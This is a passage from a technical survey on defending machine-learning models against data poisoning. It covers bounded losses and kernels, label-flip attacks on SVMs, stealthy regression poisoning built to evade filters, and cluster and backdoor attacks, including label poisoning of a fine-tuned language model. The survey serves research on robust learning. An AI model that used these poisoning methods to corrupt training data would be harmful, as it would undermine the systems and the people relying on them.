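The proof works only if the loss has a ceiling B, which limits A(g), the good function's loss on the attack points. The hinge loss has no ceiling. In the earlier example with 99 honest points and one attack point at x = 100, the good classifier w = 1 has a hinge loss of 101 on the attack point. The bound on the excess risk is then 0.01 × 101/0.99, or 1.02, which is too weak to rule out errors on every honest point, and the trained SVM did misclassify all of them. With the ramp loss, the excess risk is at most 1%, plus 10% for the penalty.

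A bounded kernel partly restores the argument for the hinge loss, because the hinge loss of g then never exceeds 1 + κ‖g‖. With κ = 1 and a norm of 1.5, 5% poison adds at most 13.2 percentage points to the hinge risk, compared with 5.3 for the ramp loss. The hinge-loss guarantee is looser, but ordinary SVM training does reach the minimum it applies to. Steinhardt and colleagues' certificate uses the same reasoning but replaces B with the largest loss on any permitted point.

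### No learner can do much better

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that requests examples one at a time. The attacker supplies each example with probability β. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below e unless β is less than e/(1 + e). An attacker who supplies a share β of the examples can therefore force an error of about β/(1 − β). This matches the guarantee for B = 1 when some classifier fits the clean data perfectly. At 5% poison, both figures are 5.3%.

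The proof uses two candidate classifiers that agree on two common inputs but disagree on two rare ones, u and w. The first classifier labels u positive and w negative, and the second swaps these labels. The learner requests positive and negative examples separately, and each rare input makes up a share e of its class. If the first classifier is correct, the attacker inserts w among the positives and u among the negatives. If the second is correct, the attacker does the opposite. Among the positive examples, the genuine rare input then has a share (1 − β)e and the inserted one a share β. These shares are equal when β = e/(1 + e). The data then look identical in both cases, so whatever the learner decides about u and w is wrong in at least one case.

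An attacker who sees the whole sample before choosing which points to corrupt can do more damage. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a best achievable error of 2η for this attacker, where η is the corruption rate. This matches the 2εB bound for replacement. Both limits apply to deterministic classifiers, and randomised ones can do somewhat better.

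Limiting the learner's computing time can widen the gap between the two attackers. If one-way functions exist, as cryptographers generally assume, then for any factor r there is a learning problem on which some fast algorithm tolerates corruption of randomly selected points at a rate η, but no fast algorithm tolerates corruption of chosen points at even η/r. Blanc and colleagues built these problems for the proof. They also found that the two kinds of corruption are essentially equally hard to handle when the learner must cope with every possible input distribution.

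Kearns and Li's limit also allows for any clean distribution, including one with rare inputs that the attacker can imitate. Learners can avoid the limit under stronger assumptions about the clean data. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) describes recent algorithms that tolerate a constant share of malicious examples, no matter how low the target error is, when the clean data are concentrated and a large margin separates the classes.

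### Finding the global minimum is hard

Blanc and colleagues note that a learner with unlimited time can achieve an error proportional to η against either attacker by searching for the classifier that agrees with the most training labels. Achieving the same error quickly is difficult.

A halfspace is a linear classifier that labels each input by which side of a plane it lies on. Suppose the best halfspace misclassifies a fraction opt of the training points. Scaling up its weights gives every correctly classified point a margin of at least 1, which makes its ramp risk exactly opt. If λ is small enough that the penalty on these scaled weights is below 1/n, the global minimiser of the ramp objective must also misclassify exactly a fraction opt of the points. A fast method that always found this minimiser would therefore always find a best halfspace.

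Johnson and Preparata proved in 1978 that that problem is NP-hard, as *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) recounts. Results from 2006 show that even if some halfspace fits 99% of the points, finding one that fits 51% is NP-hard. The 2017 paper extends this to learners that may use polynomials of any fixed degree instead of planes. Other types of classifier do not avoid the problem either, if certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, according to *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (2022).

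These are worst-case results, and training can still succeed for some distributions of the clean inputs.

### When gradient descent succeeds

Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, considered an attacker who flips any labels but leaves the inputs alone. They used the bounded loss

1/(1 + exp(y⟨w, x⟩/σ)),

with the weight vector w held at length 1. The parameter σ sets how quickly the loss moves between 0 and 1.

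The clean inputs must have mean zero and the same variance in every direction. The density of their projection onto any plane must also be above a constant near the centre, below a constant everywhere, and small enough far out. Gaussian and other log-concave distributions meet these conditions, as do some with heavy tails. Let opt now be the smallest error of any halfspace on the poisoned distribution. Stochastic gradient descent finds a halfspace with error at most a constant times opt, plus a chosen tolerance α. For d features it needs about d/α⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

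The method does not have to find the global minimum. Most of the gradient comes from points within a distance of about σ from the current boundary. The attacker's flipped labels may dominate that band if σ is too small, but the honest points outweigh them if σ is a large enough multiple of opt. The gradient then nearly vanishes only close to the direction of a best halfspace or its exact opposite. The algorithm does not know opt, so it tries several values of σ.

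Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that no convex loss achieves this. Their attacker flips the labels of most points beyond a certain distance from the centre. These are leverage points, which a convex loss cannot ignore. One set of flips defeats every convex, non-decreasing loss. The damage depends on how far out the clean data reach:

| Clean inputs | Error under any convex loss, at least a constant times | Error under the sigmoid loss, at most a constant times | Ratio of the two expressions at opt = 1% |
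|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | opt·√log(1/opt) | opt | 2.1 |
| Log-concave | opt·log(1/opt) | opt | 4.6 |
| Heavy-tailed, s = 3 | opt^(2/3) | opt | 4.6 |

The ratios leave out constants that matter here. For Gaussian inputs, the proof as written requires σ to be more than ten million times opt. So the theorem explains why a bounded loss can work, but it gives no guarantee for a model trained on data with 1% poison.

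Later work narrowed the gap between convex and bounded losses. Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, showed that ordinary logistic regression can have an error of order √opt even on inputs that satisfy the conditions above. The constant in their lower bound is small, so the bound exceeds opt only when opt is below about 0.003%. If the density of the inputs also changes smoothly with direction, logistic regression does nearly as well as the sigmoid loss. Without that condition, the learner can add a second convex step, which starts from the logistic solution and minimises a form of hinge loss over a restricted set of weights. The error is then at most a constant times opt·log(1/opt), plus α, with only about d/α² examples. This is consistent with the theorem on convex losses, which covers only a single convex objective.

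An attacker may also change the inputs. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, cite earlier algorithms that handle this for log-concave inputs. They give the first fully polynomial-time algorithm for features that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the attacker corrupts a share η of the examples, the error is at most of order η^(1/c) for some constant c. When only labels are corrupted, their proof gives c = 25, though they think a smaller value may be possible. With c = 25 and 1% of the labels corrupted, η^(1/c) is about 0.83, so the guarantee is not yet useful in practice.

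For Gaussian inputs, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also cite polynomial-time algorithms with error (1 + μ)opt + α for any fixed μ above zero. However, *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error of opt + 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c), for any c above zero, if Learning With Errors, a standard cryptographic problem, is as hard as most experts believe.

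### Random label errors and chosen ones

Much of the evidence for bounded losses comes from random label noise, which differs importantly from poisoning. Even random noise can cause learning with a convex loss to fail. In *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, Long and Servedio (2010) studied AdaBoost and other boosting methods that minimise a convex loss. For any noise rate above zero, they constructed a simple dataset that these methods learn easily without noise but classify with no better than 50% accuracy when trained with noise. Stopping early or limiting the total weight of the combined classifiers does not help.

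Their example has four positive points with two features: (1, 0), (γ, 5γ) and two copies of (γ, −γ), where γ is small. Without noise, a positive weight on the first feature classifies all four correctly. With noise, some copies of (1, 0) carry the wrong label. A large weight on the first feature would give those copies a high loss, so the weight stays moderate. The second feature then determines how the other three points are classified. The point (γ, 5γ) pushes the second feature's weight up more than the two copies of (γ, −γ) push it down, so the classifier gets both copies of (γ, −γ) wrong.

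The model class matters here as well as the loss. *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023) argues that the failure comes from restricting the model to linear separators, not from the convex losses or the algorithms. A model that could treat the three distinct inputs separately would not fail on this dataset.

Some losses are immune to uniform random noise. A loss is *symmetric* if its values over all possible labels add up to the same constant C for every prediction. Suppose there are k classes, and each label changes with probability η to one of the other k − 1, chosen at random. The expected risk on the noisy data is then

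(1 − η)R(f) + η(C − R(f))/(k − 1) = (1 − ηk/(k − 1))·R(f) + ηC/(k − 1).

If η is below (k − 1)/k, the factor multiplying R(f) is positive, so the same function minimises the clean and the noisy risk. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry proved this in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The result allows noise rates below 50% with two classes and below 90% with ten. The sigmoid loss and the mean absolute error between the predicted class probabilities and the label are both symmetric. The ramp loss min(1, hinge) is not, because its values for the two labels add up to 2 at the boundary and to 1 beyond the margin. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) reports that models trained with symmetric losses usually underfit.

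The result does not cover an attacker who picks which labels to flip. Ghosh and colleagues considered noise whose rate depends on the input, but with k classes the rate must stay below (k − 1)/k at every input. For two classes, if the best clean risk is ρ and the highest noise rate at any input is η_max, the clean risk after training is at most ρ/(1 − 2η_max). With ρ = 2% and η_max = 40%, this bound is 10%. An attacker who flips every label in a small region makes the rate there 100%, so the bound no longer applies, even if the region holds only 1% of the data. *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins* (2020) describes adversarial label noise as flips whose probability can take any value from 0 to 1 at each input.

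Newer papers keep similar conditions. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) states its guarantee for uniform noise, and *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) requires clean labels to dominate. The 2εB bound needs no such condition, but its guarantee is weaker. If an attacker chooses 5% of the labels to flip, the bound allows the risk to rise by up to 10 percentage points under a loss of at most 1, whereas 40% uniform noise leaves the minimiser of a symmetric loss unchanged, given enough data.

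Symmetry also does not make a loss bounded. The two-class loss 1 − y·f(x) is symmetric because its values for the two labels always add up to 2, but it is linear in f(x) and therefore unbounded. In the example with 99 clean points, one attack point at x = 100 reverses the classifier under this loss too.

Symmetry helps against an attacker in one way. Two training points with the same input and opposite labels add the same constant to every function's total loss, so they cannot change the minimiser when there is no penalty. Blanc and colleagues proved that a fast learner that ignores such contradictory pairs, and tolerates corruption of randomly selected points at a rate η, can be converted into one that tolerates corruption of points the attacker chooses, at any rate below η/2.

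### Using a bounded kernel to compare distributions

A bounded kernel can also protect against poisoning when fitting a probability model. Averaging the vectors Φ(x) over a distribution P gives a single vector μ_P. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between P and another distribution Q is the length of μ_P − μ_Q. With an RBF kernel, the MMD is zero only if P and Q are identical.

Suppose κ = 1 and the attacker mixes a share ε of a distribution A into P. The average vector moves by ε(μ_A − μ_P), whose length is at most 2ε because μ_A and μ_P each have length at most 1. So the attacker can change the measured distance between the data and any model by at most 2ε, however extreme the attack points are.

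*Finite sample properties of parametric MMD estimation* (Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier, 2019) studies the estimator that chooses the model with the smallest MMD to the data. The attack can make the chosen model look up to 2ε closer than it is and the best model up to 2ε further away, so the chosen model is at most 4ε further from the clean distribution than the best one. Sampling adds at most 2/√n on average for n independent observations, whatever the model.

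Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit such a model, has no comparable protection. Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier give the example of a uniform distribution on [0, θ], where the maximum likelihood estimate of θ is the largest observation. If nearly all the data lie between 0 and 0.1 but about two points fall between 0.1 and 0.9, the largest of those points is the estimate, however large the sample is.

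A small MMD does not guarantee an accurate parameter estimate. Suppose the data come from a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean, and the kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/4). With 5% poison and a large sample, the MMD error is at most 0.2, so the estimated mean is off by at most 0.48 standard deviations. But if the data have 20 independent features and the kernel keeps the same width, the MMD between any two of these normal distributions is at most 0.045, so a limit of 0.2 does not constrain the estimated mean. The designer has to widen the kernel as the number of features grows.

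*Universal Robust Regression via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Alquier and Gerber, 2020) extended the method to regression models, including logistic regression. When the attacker corrupts only the responses, the average error in MMD is at most 4ε + 2/√n above that of the best fit. Computing the estimator takes time proportional to n², which generally limits it to a few thousand points. Alquier and Gerber also propose a version that takes time proportional to n. They prove that its influence function is bounded, but give no guarantee against arbitrary replacement. The R package *regMMD* (2025) implements both estimation and regression.

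Training is still difficult with a bounded distance. Alquier and Gerber warn that their objectives are typically non-convex with several local minima, particularly when there are outliers, so the starting point has to be chosen carefully. They recommend starting from the maximum likelihood estimate where it is easy to compute, but an attacker can move that estimate, just as they can move the starting model in ramp-loss training.

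## How have these defences done against attacks in experiments?

The guarantees for bounded kernels require strong regularisation, and most guarantees for bounded losses require training to find the global minimum. Practitioners often meet neither condition, because they choose the regularisation that gives the best accuracy and train non-convex models with local methods. Experiments can show how much protection remains under these ordinary settings.

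### Label flips against linear and RBF kernels

A bounded kernel limits what an attacker gains by moving a point far away, as in the 2012 attack on the SVM, but an attacker who can only change labels cannot move points at all. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues tested this kind of attacker against linear and RBF kernels in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022, first appeared in 2015).

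Their attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, and may flip a fixed number of labels. Finding the most harmful set of flips is NP-hard, so they used four heuristics:

- *alfa* looks for labels that the clean SVM fits badly but some other SVM fits well.
- *alfa-cr* treats the labels as continuous numbers, adjusts them by gradient ascent, and turns the largest changes into flips.
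- *alfa-tilt* draws many candidate sets of flips at random and keeps the one that turns the weight vector furthest.
- *Correlated clusters* gradually builds up groups of flips that raise the error together.

For comparison, they also flipped labels at random, flipped those nearest the decision boundary, and flipped those farthest from it.

Xiao and colleagues trained an RBF SVM on 200 points in the plane, in two classes separated by a parabola. Flipping 20 labels raised its error from 2.5% to 21.75%. They then took 500 training points from each of five public datasets. With 20% of the labels flipped, the four heuristic attacks brought the error close to 50%, while the three simple attacks hardly raised it to 30%. The heuristic attacks worked about equally well against both kernels.

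Xiao and colleagues conclude that a bounded kernel does not help against label flips. They add that a non-linear kernel may even increase the damage, because a few well-chosen flips can bend a flexible decision boundary.

The kernels differed in one respect. Flipping the labels farthest from the boundary worked rather well against linear SVMs but not against RBF SVMs. Xiao and colleagues infer that distant flips may generally matter less to non-linear SVMs. A likely reason is that points far from the boundary tend to have high leverage under a linear kernel, and an RBF kernel removes that leverage. The points farthest from an RBF SVM's boundary are those with the largest predictions. They usually lie among many others of their own class, so the correct labels nearby outweigh a single flipped one.

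Defenders still cannot safely ignore confidently classified points. The alfa-tilt attack preferentially flips the labels of these points, and it was among the strongest attacks on two of the datasets. Its flips in the two classes are also coordinated so that they all turn the boundary the same way.

### How C and γ affected the results

Xiao and colleagues used cross-validation to choose C, the maximum weight of a training point, and γ, which sets how local the RBF kernel is. They then used the same values at every level of contamination. The table gives their settings for the RBF kernel, with the corresponding λ for 500 training points. The last column gives the stability bound on how far one flipped label could move a prediction, which is 2C when κ = 1.

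| Dataset | γ | C | λ | Limit on the change from one flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dna | 0.0078 | 1 | 0.001 | 2 |
| splice | 0.062 | 4 | 0.00025 | 8 |
| acoustic | 0.062 | 8 | 0.000125 | 16 |
| seismic | 0.25 | 8 | 0.000125 | 16 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.12 | 64 | 0.000016 | 128 |

A change of 2 is enough to turn a prediction of +1 into −1, so the bound guaranteed nothing on any of these datasets. Xiao and colleagues write that their result "somehow contradicts" Christmann and Steinwart's case for bounded kernels. The two are compatible because the theory guarantees little protection when regularisation is this weak.

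C would have to be at most 0.01 to guarantee that flipping 50 labels, or 10% of the data, moves no prediction by more than 1. The search included one value that low, 0.0078, but cross-validation never chose it for the RBF kernel. The settings it chose allowed each point at least 100 times as much weight as the guarantee permits.

The results show no clear effect of γ. The correlated-clusters attack raised the error to almost 50% on both dna and seismic, which have the smallest and largest γ in the table. The comparison is weak, though, because the datasets and values of C also differ. A proper test would vary C and γ separately on the same data, with a new attack designed for each setting.

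### Bounded losses against random flips

Kanamori and colleagues compared three SVMs in 2014: the standard ν-SVM, which uses the hinge loss, the ramp-loss SVM, and their own robust (ν, μ)-SVM, which can ignore a fixed share of the data. They flipped randomly chosen positive labels to negative and did not optimise the attack against any of the three. Each figure below is the average error on clean test data over 30 random splits. The last three columns are for training sets with 10% of the labels flipped.

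| Dataset (training points) | Kernel | ν-SVM, no flips | ν-SVM | Ramp loss | Robust (ν, μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar (104) | Linear | 25.6% | 31.4% | 30.6% | 29.7% |
| | Gaussian | 18.1% | 25.9% | 23.0% | 24.9% |
| Breast cancer (350) | Linear | 3.3% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| | Gaussian | 3.3% | 3.8% | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| Diabetes (384) | Linear | 24.6% | 33.0% | 29.9% | 28.0% |
| | Gaussian | 24.3% | 31.5% | 29.3% | 30.2% |
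| Spam (1,000) | Linear | 8.3% | 16.6% | 15.2% | 12.9% |
| | Gaussian | 8.1% | 14.1% | 13.3% | 12.9% |
| Satellite (2,000) | Linear | 9.4% | 16.1% | 16.1% | 14.8% |
| | Gaussian | 6.3% | 13.7% | 12.6% | 11.7% |

Both robust methods reduced error modestly compared with the ν-SVM. With the linear kernel, the average reduction was 1.6 percentage points for the ramp loss and 2.8 for the robust (ν, μ)-SVM. With the Gaussian kernel, it was a little over 1 point for both. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between random splits. The smaller gains with the Gaussian kernel are consistent with a bounded loss helping less when the kernel is already bounded.

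The Gaussian kernel on its own gave the ν-SVM little protection. Label flips raised the error by an average of 5.8 points with the Gaussian kernel and 6.7 points with the linear kernel. On the Sonar and Satellite datasets, the Gaussian version lost more accuracy than the linear one.

These flips were random but harsh, because they all went from positive to negative. Only 23% of the Satellite points are positive, so flipping 10% of all labels mislabels about 43% of the positive class. At 15% contamination, the robust methods lost most of their advantage on two datasets. On the diabetes data, all three methods had errors of 34–35% with either kernel, about what a classifier would get by labelling everyone negative. On breast cancer with the Gaussian kernel, the error was 15.0% for the ν-SVM, 14.5% for the ramp loss and 16.0% for the robust (ν, μ)-SVM. About 35% of the points in both datasets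 are positive, so 15% contamination is close to the 17% limit beyond which no choice of ν gives a breakdown guarantee.

The results also depended on how the settings were tuned. Kanamori and colleagues chose all the settings by five-fold cross-validation on the contaminated data, as a real defender might have to. When they used a single validation set instead, the robust (ν, μ)-SVM was no longer reliably better than the others. They attribute this to the method having two settings to tune rather than one.

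### A bounded loss against optimised attacks

In a 2020 preprint, Ding and colleagues compared nine methods under alfa's label flips. One was an SVM with the *rescaled hinge loss*, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2017. This loss is proportional to 1 − exp(−η·hinge), where η is a positive constant, so it levels off for badly fitted points much as the Welsch loss does. Training alternates between fitting a weighted SVM and lowering the weights of the points with a large hinge loss. Ding and colleagues stopped it after 3 or 10 rounds.

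They compared it with several data filters, including one based on DBSCAN, a clustering method that links points in dense regions and treats isolated points as outliers. This filter-based defence runs DBSCAN on each class separately, keeps only the largest cluster from each, and trains an ordinary SVM on the remaining points.

The version that Ding and colleagues published in 2021 added the min-max attack of Koh and colleagues, which chooses inputs as well as labels. They tested linear and RBF kernels at 4% to 10% contamination, on synthetic data and three real datasets of 1,520 to 8,124 points. On the synthetic data, every method lost accuracy as contamination grew, but DBSCAN lost much less than the rest, including the SVM with the bounded loss. DBSCAN also did considerably better on the real data. They plotted the accuracies instead of tabulating them, so the exact size of DBSCAN's lead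 is hard to state.

In the Mushrooms dataset, the DBSCAN filter detected the poison with an F1 score between 0.72 and 0.87, while the sphere filter scored between 0.34 and 0.69 and the slab filter at most 0.30. The F1 score combines the share of attack points caught with the share of removed points that were attack points.

DBSCAN had an advantage, however, because Ding and colleagues adjusted its radius until it removed as many points as the attacker had added, a number that a real defender seldom knows. When a filter removes that many points, its F1 score equals the share of attack points it caught. A score of 0.72 therefore means that roughly 28% of the attack points stayed in the training set.

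The experiments also used attacks that DBSCAN is well suited to detect. The min-max attack places many copies of a point together, and DBSCAN removes them if they form a separate small cluster. An attacker who knew about DBSCAN could place the poison next to the honest cluster, or link the two with a chain of intermediate points. Ding and colleagues support the method with a theorem, but it excludes these strategies by assuming that every attack point lies at least a minimum distance from the region of clean data.

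In the preprint, when the two synthetic classes overlapped, every defence became much less accurate as the data's intrinsic dimension rose. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary, however many features describe them. It made little difference when the classes were well separated.

### Attacks designed for a bounded loss

Biggio and colleagues asked in 2014 how a bounded loss would fare against an optimised poisoning attack. Neither set of experiments answers this, because Kanamori and colleagues flipped labels at random and Ding and colleagues optimised their attacks against the ordinary hinge-loss SVM. Tests in which the attacker designs the poison for a ramp, correntropy or other truncated loss appear to be rare, so the question remains largely open.

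An attack built for the hinge loss can be a poor test of a bounded loss. The alfa attack prioritises flips that have a high loss under the clean SVM. If the clean SVM classifies a point correctly with a margin of 3, flipping its label gives it a hinge loss of 4. With a margin of 0.2, the loss after the flip is only 1.2. The attack therefore tends to flip the first point, as long as another SVM can fit the new label. The ramp loss is 1 in both cases, so an attacker who designed for it would have no such preference and would look for flips that another classifier could fit easily, whatever the points' margins.

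The 2012 gradient attack stalls whenever the attack point has no weight in the decision function, and under the ramp loss it also stalls once the point is on the wrong side of the boundary. The defence then looks strong even if a better starting position would have broken it. A fair test would start the attack from many points, including some that the model fits only moderately badly, and would also try poisoning the ordinary SVM from which ramp-loss training usually begins.

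### Regression

In regression, the attacker can choose the response as well as the input. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski et al., 2018) introduced an influential attack and a defence called TRIM. TRIM repeatedly fits a model, selects the points that the model fits best, and trains the next model on those points alone. Like the robust (ν, μ)-SVM, it ignores a fixed number of badly fitted points.

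One of the 2018 attacks draws inputs that resemble the clean data, pushes each feature to an end of its permitted range, and moves the response to the end opposite the model's prediction. These points do great damage to least squares, but Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that defences which reject extreme values can detect them. They therefore designed an attack whose points are also meant to look ordinary.

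The attack maximises

α · (error on validation data) − (1 − α) · (risk of detection),

after scaling the two parts to comparable sizes. With α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and with α = 0.1 mostly about stealth. The risk of detection is the product of two average squared errors. One is measured from the clean regression line shifted up by σ, the standard deviation of the clean data's errors, and the other from the same line shifted down by σ. For a single point at a vertical distance r from the clean line, the product is

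(r² − σ²)²/4,

which is zero at r = σ or r = −σ. For a batch of points, it is zero only if they all lie σ above the line or all lie σ below it. The stealthiest attack points are therefore no further from the line than typical honest points, but within a batch they all err in the same direction.

Huber's loss offers little defence against points at a distance of σ. As long as its threshold for large errors is above σ, such a point contributes exactly the same gradient as it would under least squares.

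Attackers who make their poison hard to detect also limit the damage it can do. If a share ε of the data has ordinary inputs but responses that are too high by σ, the standard deviation of the noise, a least-squares line moves up by about εσ and its mean squared error grows by a factor of 1 + ε². With 30% of the data poisoned, the error grows by 9%. An attacker who also chooses the inputs can tilt the line and do more harm.

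Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested linear regression on four datasets with 253 to 9,868 training points, replacing up to 45% of the data. They consider such high levels of poisoning realistic when the data come from many identical sensors with the same security flaw. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. The defences included Huber's loss, TRIM and SEVER. SEVER looks for points whose loss gradients are unusually large in the directions where the gradients vary most. In linear regression, a point's gradient is the slope of its loss times its input, and it determines how the point pushes the fitted model.

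Huber's loss did poorly at every level of stealth on all the datasets except Appliances, which records household energy use. Even against the most aggressive attack (α = 1), some defences helped only at low contamination, for example below 15%, and otherwise made the error worse than no defence. Against the stealthiest attack, most of the defences did more harm than good.

Part of this harm came from the settings. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set the defences that need a rejection rate to discard 40% of the training points at every level of contamination. When 5% of the points were poisoned, at least seven-eighths of the discarded points were clean. The high rejection rate does not explain the failure of Huber's loss, which discards nothing.

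A synthetic example shows how TRIM can fail even when it is given the number of attack points. The clean data followed the line y = 0.8x with some noise. TRIM worked with 20% poison, but from about 24% it began to keep attack points. By then the fitted line had moved so far towards the poison that clean points could have larger errors than attack points, so keeping the points with the smallest errors favoured the attacker. The same problem arises when an attacker controls the starting model for a ramp-loss SVM.

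Regularisation could not help in these tests either, because Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set λ to zero. They had tried choosing λ by cross-validation on clean data, but this gave a value so small that it made almost no difference. Tuning for clean accuracy also left hardly any regularisation in the SVMs of Xiao and colleagues.

The 2026 paper also proposes a defence, BayesClean, which fits a Bayesian model and rejects points that are too far from its predictions relative to the model's uncertainty. When the poison contradicts the honest data, this uncertainty grows and BayesClean accepts a wider range of points. BayesClean beat most other defences once the poison exceeded 20–30% of the data, even against stealthy attacks, but it has not been tested against attacks designed with it in mind.

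### Training against label flips

A learner can also prepare for flipped labels by practising on them. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, present a method called FLORAL that trains a kernel SVM in this way. In each round, it does the following:

1. It ranks the training points by their current weights in the SVM, which lie between 0 and C.
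2. It picks k points at random from the B points with the highest weights and flips their labels.
3. It takes one gradient step towards the SVM solution for the altered labels.
4. It adjusts the weights so that they stay between 0 and C and balance across the two classes.

The next round starts from the original labels and the new weights. Random selection makes training less likely to settle into a poor local solution.

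Bal and colleagues report that FLORAL also repairs labels that were poisoned before training, probably because of how it ranks points. A point with a poisoned label that the SVM fits badly has the maximum weight C, so FLORAL may flip the label back to the correct one. A ramp-loss SVM would drop such a point, whereas FLORAL sometimes trains on it with its label reversed. Many honest points near the boundary also have high weights, so FLORAL flips some correct labels too.

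In one experiment, between 10% and 40% of the labels of the most influential reviews in the IMDB film review dataset were poisoned. RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on these labels, lost much of its accuracy, while FLORAL stayed significantly more accurate. Across all the tests, FLORAL kept higher accuracy than the other methods as the attacker's budget grew. FLORAL was also tested against alfa and alfa-tilt, two attacks designed for an ordinary SVM.

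FLORAL still limits each point's weight to C, and with an RBF kernel its Φ(x) is also bounded. Any advantage over an ordinary SVM with the same kernel and C would therefore have to come from the practice flips. Its theory is weaker than the theory for bounded influence in one respect. Bal and colleagues prove that training converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium between the learner and the simulated attacker, but this does not limit the error a real attacker can cause.

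### Small datasets and attackers who did not adapt

Nearly all of these experiments used small datasets, and the classification tasks were mostly binary. Xiao and colleagues trained on 500 points at a time, Kanamori and colleagues on at most 2,000, and the largest regression dataset had fewer than 10,000. At these sizes, 10% contamination can mean as few as 10 flipped labels, whereas in a dataset of a million points it would mean 100,000. The results are therefore little evidence of how the defences would do against an attacker who controls a tiny share of a very large dataset.

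The attackers also rarely adapted to the defence. The main exception is Koh and colleagues, who designed their attacks to get past known filters. The regression attackers did not know which defence they faced, yet they defeated most defences by trying to make their poisoned data look ordinary. The good results for the ramp loss, DBSCAN, BayesClean and FLORAL are therefore probably optimistic, since an attacker who knew the defence could do at least as much damage.

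## Can many attack points succeed together when each has little influence?

Attack points that each have little influence can still have a large effect together. The bound of 2εκL/λ on the change in the learned function grows in proportion to the attacker's share ε of the training data. The attacker can choose where to place the attack points, for example by concentrating them in a small part of the input space where there are few honest points to counteract them. In data with many features, the attacker can also use points that each look ordinary but all push the model in the same direction.

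### Many points in one place

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, calculated what a cluster of m nearly identical attack points does to kernel ridge regression, which combines the squared loss with the penalty λ‖f‖². Let ζ be the position of the cluster, y its label and x₀ the input that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. Write k for k(ζ, ζ) and k₀ for k(x₀, ζ). The prediction at x₀ then shifts by

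**k₀·y·m/(nλ + k·m).**

The formula follows from summing the attack points' pushes. The squared loss has slope −2(y − f(ζ)), so each attack point adds Φ(ζ) with weight (y − f(ζ))/(nλ). If no other data affect the prediction at ζ, then f(ζ) = km(y − f(ζ))/(nλ), which gives f(ζ) = kmy/(nλ + km). The prediction at x₀ is k₀/k times f(ζ). Granziol assumes that the cluster is tight and the clean data have a negligible effect at the target.

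With an RBF kernel, n = 1,000, λ = 0.01 and the cluster placed at the target, k = k₀ = 1. One attack point then shifts the prediction by 0.09, ten shift it by 0.5 and forty by 0.8. The shift grows almost in proportion to m at first, then levels off at 1 because the pushes weaken as the model fits the attack points better. Each point in the cluster of forty contributes 0.02, but deleting one would lower the prediction by only 0.004, so a defender who measured the influence of points one at a time would probably miss them.

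Regularisation determines how many points the attacker needs. Shifting the prediction by 0.5 takes nλ points, which is 1% of the data at λ = 0.01. At λ = 0.0001, a single point among 1,000 shifts it by 0.91.

Honest points at the target make the attack harder. If c honest points with label −1 lie there, the prediction at the target is (m − c)/(nλ + m + c). With 100 honest points and no attack points, the prediction is −0.91. Adding 40 attack points weakens it to −0.4, but the predicted class stays the same.

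### The same cluster under the ramp loss

Granziol's formula is for the squared loss, but the ramp loss allows a similar calculation. Suppose all m attack points lie exactly at the target with label +1, the kernel is RBF, the model has no offset, and the kernel value between the target and every clean point is zero. The prediction at the target starts at 0. If training changes it to a, the part of the objective that depends on a is

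(m/n)·min(1, max(0, 1 − a)) + λa².

A negative a would leave the loss at its ceiling and add to the penalty, so the minimum cannot lie there. Between 0 and 1, the ramp loss is the same as the hinge loss, and the expression becomes (m/n)(1 − a) + λa². Its minimum is at a = m/(2nλ), unless that exceeds 1, where the loss reaches zero. The shift is therefore

**min(1, m/(2nλ)).**

With n = 1,000 and λ = 0.01, one attack point shifts the prediction by 0.05, ten by 0.5 and twenty by 1, a full margin. The hinge loss gives the same figures. The ramp loss's ceiling of 1 never takes effect, because the attack points start with a margin of 0, where the loss has just reached that ceiling, and training only lowers their loss. This result holds at the global minimum, so better optimisation would not help the defender.

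The ramp loss helps where honest points outnumber the attack points, because its prediction follows the local majority. With 30 honest points and 20 attack points at the target, the hinge loss gives a prediction of −0.5. The ramp loss gives −1, the same prediction as without the attack points.

### Why backdoors escape a loss ceiling

A backdoor attacker adds a trigger that clean inputs do not contain, so the clean training points do not counteract the attack points. The model can then fit both. Once it does, the attack points have a low loss, so bounding the loss does not reduce their influence.

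The attacker still has to overcome the resemblance between a triggered input and the clean input beneath the trigger. Suppose many honest points at one clean input hold the prediction there at −1, and the kernel value between this input and its triggered version is ρ. Without the attack, the prediction for the triggered version is −ρ. Raising it to q while keeping the clean prediction at −1 adds

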